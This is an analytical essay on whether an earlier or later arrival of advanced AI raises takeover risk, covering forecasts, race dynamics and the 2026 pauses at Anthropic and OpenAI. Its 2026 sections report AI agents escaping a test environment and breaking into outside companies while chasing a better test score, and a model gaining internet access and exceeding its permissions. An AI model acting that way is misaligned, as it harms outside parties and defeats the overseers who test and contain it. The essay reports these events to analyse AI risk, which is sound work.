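| Who leads | Very likely one of today's leading US companies | Probably a US company or government project, possibly a newcomer, with a substantial chance of China | The US and China about equally likely |
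| Spread of AI | Limited outside software | A decade of use at today's level or better | Long-standing use throughout the economy |
| Takeoff | Fast, mostly through better software | Probably slower | Probably slower still |
| AI safety field | Rich, but unable to spend most of its money in time | More time to train people and start projects | Twenty more years of learning, but perhaps few good ways left to spend money |

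In the 2027 scenario, governments make little use of AI, the US government has made no major investment in safety research, and there are no binding international agreements. In the 2035 scenario, officials have had time to get used to AI and are probably better at adopting it. They may have lived through an "AI winter", a slump in progress and investment. Forethought expects a decade of widespread AI to bring better tools for reasoning and research, but also more propaganda and a greater risk of engineered diseases. It weakly expects the benefits to be larger.

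### What avoiding a takeover is worth

Forethought distinguishes between preventing an AI takeover and improving the future if no takeover happens. A footnote in the newsletter edition, Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, puts this into a formula for the value of acting in a given scenario:

gain = (*P*₁ − *P*₀) × *K*₀ + *P*₁ × (*K*₁ − *K*₀)

Here *P* is the chance of avoiding a takeover, and *K* is the value of the future if people avoid one, on a scale from 0 (the future after a takeover) to 1 (the best future humanity could achieve). The subscript 0 means without the extra work and 1 means with it. The first term is the gain from preventing takeover, and the second is the gain from improving the future if there is no takeover.

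Reducing the risk of takeover is therefore worth more when the future would otherwise go well. Mia and Will, who wrote the note, each estimated *K* as a chain of conditional probabilities, much as Carlsmith did for catastrophe. In this chain, people first have to avoid a seizure of power by fewer than twenty individuals, then avoid other disasters such as war and pandemics. People with good enough values have to be in charge, and they have to avoid mistakes when they reflect on those values and bargain with others.

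| Value of the future without a takeover | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| Will | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

Mia and Will both give 2035 the highest value. On these figures, someone choosing between 2027 and 2035 should plan for 2027 only if they could reduce takeover risk by at least 29% (Mia) or 54% (Will) more in that scenario than in the 2035 one. Forethought thinks experienced researchers who can start now may well meet that condition. Funders probably don't, because a short timeline leaves little time to hire and train people, so Forethought advises them to plan for dates closer to 2035. It tentatively advises people who want to improve the future after a successful transition to plan for 2045.

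Mia's four probabilities for 2045 multiply to 0.16, not 0.14. The order stays the same, but the advantage of 2035 over 2045 falls from 93% to 75%.

China is a large part of the reason the value doesn't keep rising as the arrival date gets later. Mia assumes that the danger of a few people seizing power depends on which country gains a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to dominate everyone else.

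| Mia's assumptions | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the US gains the advantage | 85% | 55% | 35% |
| Chance of a seizure of power if it does | 22% | 10% | 7% |
| Chance that China gains the advantage | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| Chance of extreme concentration of power if it does | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Total risk | 24% | 20.5% | 27.5% |

She rounded the totals to 24%, 20% and 25%. The US risk falls steadily over time because a slower takeoff and a better-prepared world make a coup harder. The Chinese part of the risk rises from 5 percentage points to 25. If the 50% for China were 40%, arrival in 2045 would be about as risky as arrival in 2027, and if it were below about 15%, 2045 would be the safest of the three dates. The ranking of the dates therefore depends heavily on a guess about Chinese politics decades ahead, which neither author defends in any detail.

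These risks come from people misusing AI that does what they want, so Carlsmith's premises don't cover them. They still affect which date is best overall, because a late arrival could make takeover less likely but the rest of the future worse. The next table shows Mia's values, with 0.16 for 2045, multiplied by the chance of avoiding catastrophe in Lifland's 2022 thread.

| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
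|---|---|---|---|
| With Lifland's own estimates | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| With his readers' medians | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

The combination is approximate because Lifland asked about any catastrophe caused by AI and used wider periods. Arrival in 2035 comes out best with either set of figures. Arrival in 2045 is clearly better than arrival in 2027 only with the readers' figures, in which the risk of catastrophe falls steeply over time.

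Forethought's researchers don't put much trust in their numbers, several of which they call "illegible guesses". Mia's values for 2027 and 2035 are four to five times Will's, a much bigger gap than either of them finds between dates. Before the exercise, they thought later dates would probably have more valuable futures. Afterwards, they thought that a slightly different model, or the same model on another day, could easily have ranked 2027 first.

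### Alignment at each date

Forethought thinks the risk of takeover is quite likely lower if advanced AI arrives later, though it gives no probability for any of the three dates. Most of its reasons concern the difficulty of alignment. Arrival in 2035 or 2045 instead of 2027 would give researchers eight or eighteen more years to make progress in science, mathematics, philosophy and cybersecurity, perhaps with help from AI at about today's level.

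Money and people would also accumulate. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism movement, which supplies much of both to AI safety, has grown by 10–25% a year. At those rates, its resources would multiply by 2–6 in eight years and by 6–55 in eighteen. The movement can also lose resources. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that later collapsed, accounted for $16.5 billion of the $46 billion that donors had committed by 2021. Even steady growth would help less with research that has to happen in sequence.

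Forethought also expects a later takeoff to be slower. Three feedback loops could drive a takeoff: better software, better chip designs and more chip production. The software loop runs fastest, and AI will probably automate it first. If improvements in AI are hard to find, advanced AI will also arrive later and take off more slowly. This second reason wouldn't apply to a deliberate delay, such as the fifteen-year ban Kokotajlo imagined. A slow takeoff should make alignment easier, because developers plan to use trusted weaker models to train, monitor and restrain stronger ones, which works less well when the stronger model is far ahead.

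The best argument for early arrival, in Forethought's view, is that today's methods may be unusually safe. Developers train current models on human text, which gives the models a detailed grasp of human values before anyone tries to make them behave well. A system that had learned from scratch to win strategy games such as StarCraft would have no such grasp. An early superintelligence would probably come from today's methods, while a late one might not. *Steelmanning OpenAI's Short Timelines Slow Takeoff Goal* goes further, arguing that alignment research becomes much harder if the technology that turns into AGI in ten years is as unexpected as language models were ten years earlier.

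The argument requires only that today's methods be safer than whatever might replace them. They could still be unsafe, because a system can understand human values without sharing them, and it could use that understanding to deceive the people who test it. To illustrate with invented numbers how much the difference could matter, suppose that if AI arrives in 2027, the chance that alignment proves much harder is 50% for familiar systems and 80% for unfamiliar ones. Suppose also that by 2045 research has lowered these chances to 30% and 70%.

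| Arrival | Chance that the systems are familiar | Chance that alignment is much harder |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 95% | 51.5% |
| 2045, if today's methods probably last | 60% | 46% |
| 2045, if they probably don't | 40% | 54% |

In the last row, the later date is worse even though eighteen years of research helped with both kinds of system. The result depends on how long the methods keep working, which is partly why a delay of a few years is easier to defend on alignment grounds than a delay of decades.

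### Pressure to deploy at each date

The note's scenarios differ in who would decide whether to release unsafe systems, though the note doesn't estimate how tempted those people would be. If advanced AI arrives early, the people running today's leading companies would probably decide. Many AI safety researchers work at or with those companies, which makes the companies more likely to use a new safety method. If it arrives later, the leaders could be newcomers, a government project or Chinese developers, and Forethought expects safety researchers to have less influence over any of them.

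A government that had lived with AI for a decade or two would be better placed to restrain developers than one surprised in 2027. It would have had longer to learn about the risk of takeover and to fund work on it. If takeoff were also slower, the government could keep responding after the danger became obvious.

A later date could therefore give regulators more power and put less cautious people in charge of the leading projects. Even with equal odds for the US and China in 2045, either country could be years ahead, and in the race model, the gap between competitors matters more than who they are. If more countries could compete, the gaps would probably be smaller and negotiations harder, though Forethought doesn't make this argument.

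One commenter on *Are short timelines actually bad?*, a 2023 forum post, thought that short timelines raise the risk of accidents because the technical problem remains unsolved, but also tend to slow takeoff. A slow takeoff gives researchers more chances to learn from mistakes, but it also gives companies more time to compete and puts them under more economic pressure to deploy unsafe models. On balance, the commenter tentatively preferred long timelines with a fast takeoff.

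Another commenter replied that a slow takeoff would produce warning shots, which would improve governance and reduce the pressure to rush. They also said that short timelines would give Chinese companies less chance to take the lead, though this matters less if the alternative is arrival in 10 years than if it is arrival in 30. The first commenter agreed, and was more worried about American companies racing one another, because those companies seemed at the time to be several years ahead of China's.

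### Altman's case for an early start

In February 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that an early arrival could be safer. He favoured releasing gradually stronger systems so that society can adapt to each. He sorted the possible futures by whether timelines are short or long and whether takeoff is slow or fast, and wrote that many at OpenAI thought short timelines with a slow takeoff were the safest combination. Short timelines seemed "more amenable to coordination" and more likely to lead to a slow takeoff, because there would be "less of a compute overhang".

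A compute overhang is computing power that developers could quickly put to use but haven't yet. A chip engineer commenting on *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety* imagined investors ignoring AI for twenty years while computing became 256 times cheaper. A project that costs $7 trillion today would cost about $27 billion, and someone who then discovered how to build AGI could scale it up almost at once. If people had been building AI all along, each improvement would have had to wait for more chips.

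Altman's claim is about how fast takeoff is likely to be at each date. If takeoff were equally slow in both cases, a late arrival would give researchers the same amount of time during takeoff and more time before it.

Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, gives the main reply. Every advance today, even a harmless chatbot, also brings the dangerous systems closer. Metaculus had moved its date for superintelligence from 2043 to 2031, leaving alignment researchers eight years instead of twenty, though Alexander thought this was something of an overreaction. He guessed at three ways in which OpenAI might justify the loss:

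- Careful companies should stay in front now and use up their lead later, when slowing down would let researchers study systems that are really dangerous.
- Research now uses up the easy improvements in algorithms, so that an AI slightly cleverer than people couldn't find them all at once and leap ahead.
- The first frightening incident might come years before systems that could cause a catastrophe, rather than months, leaving time for a serious response.

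All of these give up time now to gain time later. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much more researchers learn from strong systems than from weak ones. Suppose, as an invented example, that they have a 2% chance of solving alignment each year while AI is weak and a 30% chance each year once it is strong but still manageable.

| Path | Years with weak AI | Years with strong AI | Chance that alignment is unsolved |
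|---|---|---|---|
| Go slowly now | 20 | 1 | 50% |
| Go fast now, and the plan works | 8 | 3 | 35% |
| Go fast now, and the plan fails | 8 | 1 | 63% |

Going fast gives up twelve early years for two late ones, so a late year has to be worth more than six early ones. Going fast is the better choice only if the plan has at least a 47% chance of working. If researchers learned faster from weak systems, at a rate of 5% a year, a plan that worked would only break even.

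Alexander doubted that the plan would work. OpenAI's rivals had matched its language models within months, so its research had moved everybody forward without creating a lasting lead. Alignment researchers told him they already had enough work to do on existing models, and one said the case for acceleration had made sense five years earlier, when there was almost nothing worth experimenting on. The plan also depends on companies becoming cautious just as their products become most valuable.

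The claim about coordination met similar doubts. *Are short timelines actually bad?* supports it by arguing that agreement is much easier within one country than between countries, and that the leading companies of 2023 took safety unusually seriously. But a commenter on the LessWrong post about Altman's essay thought releasing ChatGPT had greatly accelerated the race. In this view, an early arrival might make agreement easier only if the companies were really trying to agree.

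### Stored-up computing power

People also disagreed about what an overhang is. One reader of Altman's essay thought it would be largest on short timelines, because companies could still spend far more on computing. Another took Altman to mean the cheap computing that would accumulate during a long wait. An early arrival leaves plenty of room for a sudden jump in capability under the first definition, but little under the second.

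Delay doesn't always create an overhang. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* considers a policy that restricts the computing power used in training. It argues that rapid progress follows later only if the policy ends suddenly or someone evades it, and developers can then catch up to where they would have been without it. A limit that governments relaxed gradually would therefore be less dangerous than one that ended suddenly.

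In the discussion of Altman's chip plans, a commenter made the same point with two thought experiments. If everybody on Earth hibernated for twenty years, AI would arrive twenty years later and takeoff would be just as fast. If a century of technical and economic progress happened overnight, AI would arrive tomorrow and takeoff would last a day. Takeoff speed depends on whether the scarce resource, which many people believe is chips, grows while AI research stands still.

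By that standard, OpenAI's later conduct is hard to reconcile with the essay. In February 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Altman was in talks to raise up to $7 trillion to build more AI chips. *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety* pointed out that even 1% of that sum would nearly double the previous year's spending on chip-making equipment, and that more chips would add to the overhang Altman had warned about. Mowshowitz, quoted under the post, wrote that the plan invalidated the whole justification for OpenAI's strategy.

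According to a later addition to the post, OpenAI secured up to $1.5 trillion in computing deals in 2025, about a fifth of the $7 trillion ambition. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year, up 77% on the year before. Not all of this money is for AI chips, and the deals may never be carried out in full.

The investment has two opposite effects on overhang. It leaves less room for a sudden jump in budgets, because companies that already spend this much can't easily spend ten times more overnight. But it also means far more chips will exist if advanced AI arrives in 2028 than if it had arrived in 2024. Most of them will be in use, which limits how many a rogue system or a newcomer could get. A company that owns them could still take them back from customers and use them all for AI research.

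Altman's defenders can reply that steady building is safer than a long pause followed by a rush. The chip engineer argued that developers who use each new batch of chips immediately find problems as they go, and that specialised chips may not be able to run very different AI. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* supports the opposite conclusion for short timelines. In that model, extra investment makes takeoff significantly faster if takeoff begins before investment has reached its maximum. Once investment has reached its maximum, earlier investment doesn't change the top speed. The argument from stored-up computing power is therefore a reasonable objection to a long ban that ends abruptly, but a poor reason to buy more chips.

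### Whether the direction is settled

Over the next several years, it is fairly clear that a later arrival would make alignment easier. Advanced AI that arrived in 2032 instead of 2027 would probably be much like today's systems, and researchers would have five more years to study them. A later date could still be worse if the delay ended in a rush or developers abandoned the methods that researchers understood. Both become more plausible over decades, so the evidence is much weaker for 2045 than for 2032.

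The deployment premises should be considered separately. Strong incentives to build APS systems are likely at any date, and they would probably be even stronger in 2045 if the economy already relied on AI. It is unclear whether developers would release misaligned systems. If advanced AI arrives late, regulators may be better prepared, but the leading developers may be less careful or more evenly matched, and neither Forethought nor Altman's critics show which effect is larger. Lifland guessed in 2022 that a later date would help governance only slightly, and he was unsure for much the same reason.

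Takeoff speed, which matters most for premise 5, depends on the cause of the delay. Forethought expects a slower takeoff after a late arrival partly because AI would have proved hard to improve. Altman feared a faster one because chips would have piled up in the meantime. Both could be right, so a forecaster who knew only that AI would arrive in 2045 couldn't tell whether to expect a slower or faster takeoff.

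## What Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2026

2026 is a partial test of how AI companies behave when they expect advanced AI soon. In a July statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". If expecting an early date mainly raises the pressure to deploy, those companies should have relaxed their safety rules and released systems they had doubts about, whereas if it mainly makes them cautious, they should have slowed down. Anthropic and OpenAI did some of both.

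### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, in 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company originally promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. According to Semafor, an Anthropic executive told *TIME* that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

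Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the reasoning in more detail. Total risk depends on every developer, so if one paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The pausing company would also lose its ability to do safety research on the strongest models. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for, so it was responding to what rivals might do.

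The new version separates what Anthropic will do whatever happens from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Under the proposed industry standard, a developer of AI that could automate AI research would need a strong argument that even a powerful state couldn't cause a catastrophe by stealing or misusing the model, and that the model itself is unlikely to cause one. Anthropic's own plan lists activities such as ambitious security projects, thorough logging of AI development, and alignment assessments, and Anthropic could complete all of them without meeting that standard.

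An appendix contains three promises that depend on competitors. The promises use the term "highly capable", which for now describes a model that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is under control, and delay as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" |
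| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make a strong argument of this kind | Match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it can |
| A competitor adopts a clearly better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Neither promise to delay applies to a close race in which at least one rival is careless, the dangerous case in Armstrong's race model. Anthropic also didn't say how many months make a lead "significant". In November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If so, Anthropic would seldom have clear evidence that no competitor was close behind.

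Anthropic kept some checks. If it justifies going ahead largely because other companies' models would pose the risk anyway, both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve. Anthropic could always revise the policy, so the old pledge was never fully binding. In its April log entry, Anthropic (2026) added that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, regretted the loss of hard commitments but preferred that Anthropic drop them openly now rather than quietly later.

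Anthropic gave competition, rather than an early arrival date, as its reason for the change. But two weeks earlier, it had said that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating entry-level AI research, and that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". A promise to pause restricts a company more as the trigger gets closer. The rewrite must have taken longer than two weeks, so the February assessment can't have caused it, though the company had probably seen the threshold coming for some time. Any company nearing the threshold would face the same restriction, whether in 2026 or 2046. An early date makes it worse only if the company has had less time to prepare its safeguards or to persuade rivals to match them.

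The threshold for a highly capable model may also be close. Anthropic clarified in April that the threshold means doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities, not the productivity of researchers. METR's November finding comes close to that, although METR used a later baseline. That month Anthropic activated part of the policy just before its stock market listing, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary of a *Financial Times* report.

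OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its equivalent policy, has a similar clause. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI said it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it won't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions are stricter than Anthropic's, but they still allow OpenAI to relax its safeguards when a competitor's are weaker.

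### The pauses

In August the same framework slowed OpenAI down. On 21 July the company had disclosed that some of its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and broken into outside companies while trying to score better on a security test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Sam Altman said this was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced OpenAI to pause training. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the framework's "critical" level of hacking ability.

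At that level the framework requires OpenAI to slow development until the right safeguards are in place. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading company had previously committed to slowing one of its own models for this reason. For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, on the models it planned to deploy. It held back its largest planned run for longer to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding", as quoted in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. OpenAI restarted the run on 28 August.

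The next pause came in September, after a research model gained limited internet access it was not supposed to have. The pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests.

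Anthropic announced in August that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. On 30 November it went further, delaying pre-training (the long first stage that gives a model its basic abilities) and pausing the general release of new frontier models, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*.

| Company | What it paused | For how long | Main reason given |
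|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models for deployment | Two weeks | Stronger containment and monitoring |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned training run | Until 28 August | More evidence of alignment |
| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October | A model's unauthorised internet access |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Open-ended | The model exceeded its permissions in tests |
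| Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments | Several weeks | Alignment and security work |
| Anthropic | Pre-training of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Alignment and protection against theft |
| Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Open-ended | Better detection of misuse |

Holding back a release keeps a risky system from customers, which bears on the deployment premises, but the company can still use that system to build the next one. A training pause can delay the arrival of APS systems, though sometimes by less than the length of the pause. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) notes that Anthropic continued its smaller research projects, which will make up for some of the lost time.

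The GPT-6.1 decision is the best example from 2026 of the safeguard Carlsmith hoped for, in which ordinary tests expose a problem and the company holds the product back. The tests worked because the model misbehaved visibly. They would be less effective against a system that hid its intentions, and OpenAI had reported the same month that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor. The July and September incidents also happened during testing and research, so withholding a public release would not have prevented them. According to Reuters, Anthropic has also delayed the full internal use of one frontier model, which does address this problem.

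### How much time the pauses gained

The table uses the constant-rate model of alignment research to give a rough sense of how much each delay could help. It shows the chance that research solves alignment during the extra time, using two invented rates from earlier, 0.05 and 0.3. The calculation assumes that alignment is still unsolved and that each delay postpones the arrival date by its full length.

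| Delay | Rate of 0.05 a year | Rate of 0.3 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 11 days | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| Six weeks | 0.6% | 3.4% |
| One year | 5% | 26% |
| Two years | 10% | 45% |

Six weeks adds little even at the higher rate, which assumes that strong models have made alignment research much more productive. But a pause may also improve the research. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring work and is moving more than 100 others. Amodei also said that the company had found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its systems. If the staff transfers outlast the pause, they could matter more than the six weeks.

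Six weeks is a larger sacrifice in the race between companies. It is nearly half of a three-month lead, which is why Amodei called it substantial. In the race model, a company that gives up half its lead on precautions may still be ahead, but it can't do so repeatedly unless its rivals slow down too.

### Calls for a joint slowdown

*Pacing the Frontier* says that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration", and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing everyone down. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories wanted the ability to slow down if it ever became necessary, rather than a pause now. OpenAI endorsed the statement as a company, in a reply that thezvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open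 Letter*.

On 12 September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must now improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. He wanted "an extra year or two", partly because AI had been advancing far faster since about the summer. In this case, expecting an early date led to a call for restraint, the opposite of what a simple account of racing predicts.

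*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that within nine hours the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace. Altman agreed with Amodei, and OpenAI put off its stock market listing while it continued its safety work. But *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) listed competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit and President Trump's opposition as obstacles to coordination.

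Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, ETV Bharat reported in September. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. Trump said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to Axios. On 29 September, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but nobody can enforce these promises in court.

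By the end of November there was still no law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asked Congress for mandatory risk assessments, independent testing, evaluators inside companies and limits on the speed of development. He also wanted companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to build its successor. Anthropic adopted a 14-day waiting period, with an exemption for safety work.

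Researchers can still use the old model during a waiting period, so they lose only the extra speed the new one would have given them. Suppose a new model makes capability research 25% faster than the old one. A 14-day wait then delays progress by about 3 days, and a 90-day wait by 18 days. If the new model doubles the speed of research, the delays are 7 and 45 days. The same waiting period therefore delays progress more as AI gets better at improving itself. Amodei compared the waiting period to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reactor from running out of control.

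On the same day, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. Companies would have to prove their safeguards at each level before moving to the next. The Chinese version of UA.News' article, *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, points out that the two men didn't explain what role governments would play or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Competitors that agreed among themselves to slow down might also break antitrust law, and OpenAI had asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal.

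Critics doubted the companies' motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. A uniform slowdown would help the leading company keep its lead. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", rules that large companies can afford and small ones can't. That is a fair worry about the plan's details, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic delayed its own model before any rival had to.

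Mowshowitz objected in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (thezvi) that Anthropic is still racing. He argued that its strategy of setting a good example while competing for first place encourages other companies to compete harder as well as to behave better. The harm outweighs the benefit if even the best company's standards are too low.

Google's behaviour suggests that one company's restraint does not spread quickly. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary, counts four frontier models that Google released between mid-October and 18 November, while Anthropic was holding back its next model. On 30 November Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a global pact to keep AI under human control but did not announce a pause.

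### The warning shots of 2026

In 2021 Kokotajlo expected few or no warning shots if APS systems arrived early, and Carlsmith guessed that there would be some before 2035. Carlsmith was right by an ordinary meaning of "warning shot", because AI agents harmed outside organisations, and people survived and learned about it. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

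Kokotajlo's stricter definition also requires governments and other influential people to change their minds. The incidents clearly changed Altman's mind to some extent. The employees' statement appeared a week after OpenAI's disclosure, but it discusses automated research rather than the incidents, and the collection of its more than a thousand signatures probably began before the disclosure. The US government's position hardly changed. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a copy of an Axios article, summed up the eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay as "no new laws, no real enforcement".

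Kokotajlo's prediction that people would merely patch the problems fits what happened better. OpenAI patched the weaknesses it found and resumed training within weeks. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research found further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI said it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but as of October neither evaluator had verified this.

Beyond the companies' software patches, Anthropic agreed in October to let METR assess its models and safety practices. METR's report in November gave forecasters evidence they would not otherwise have had. Both companies now publicly support limits that would bind them. The incidents could reduce the probability of premise 4, the claim that deployed systems will cause great damage, but that depends on governments turning this support into rules before much stronger systems exist.

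The AI Futures Project's dates for a superhuman AI researcher fall about 7 to 23 months after the July incident. Carlsmith was right that early arrival doesn't rule out warning shots, but Kokotajlo may still be right that it leaves too little time to act on them.

### One year and two companies

Most of these facts come from the companies themselves. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November start date for pre-training or will see when it begins. Anthropic had mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, where a false statement carries legal risk, so the delay is probably real, but the only account of its length and reason is Anthropic's. The companies also kept selling new products. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay, and two more models ten days before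 its listing.

The effect on investors is equally hard to judge. Anthropic's shares rose 16% on the day of the second essay, which could mean that investors saw little cost in a six-week delay. But index funds had to buy the shares that day because a major stock index was adding the company.

Anthropic and OpenAI are also atypical. Both say that safety is central to their mission, and both had incidents or test results that gave them a reason to stop. Their conduct can't show what a less cautious company would do, and in the race model the least cautious company with a chance of winning often determines how cautious the others are.

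Above all, we can't compare 2026 with a version of that year in which the same companies expected AGI in 2050. New capabilities, incidents, stock market plans and shorter timelines all arrived together, so their effects are hard to separate. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose someone starts out 50% confident that early dates raise the pressure to deploy. They might put the probability of a company dropping a pledge like Anthropic's at 70% if early dates do raise the pressure and 50% if they don't. For pauses like those of 2026, they might say 40% and 60%. The dropped pledge would then raise their confidence from 50% to 58%, and the pauses would lower it to 48%. Anyone who thinks the evidence is mixed will similarly end up close to where they started.

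### How a safety finding moves the date

In 2026, OpenAI held back its largest run until it had more evidence of alignment, so concern about alignment difficulty delayed progress towards advanced AI. The expected arrival date affects estimates of alignment difficulty, and this case shows that those estimates can also affect the arrival date, in practice as well as in theory.

This can make the statistics misleading. Suppose, with invented numbers, that alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard. If it looks easy, companies keep going and the chance of early arrival is 70%. If it looks hard, they slow down and the chance is 40%.

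| | Early arrival | Late arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment is easy | 35% | 15% |
| Alignment is hard | 20% | 30% |
| Chance that alignment is hard, given the date | 36% | 67% |

Alignment is then hard in about a third of the early cases and two thirds of the late ones. The share is higher in the late cases because the companies waited when alignment was hard, not because waiting made it harder. The delay gave researchers more time.

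A forecaster who starts with the date therefore has to ask why the systems arrived early. They may have arrived early because tests went well or because companies ignored bad results, and the forecaster should estimate the later premises very differently in each case.

The effect should be larger the longer companies are willing to wait. If a forecaster gives each of the next few years a 20% chance of being the arrival year, a six-week delay lowers the chance of arrival before a given deadline by about 2 percentage points. A two-year delay, the upper end of Amodei's request, would lower it by about 40 points.
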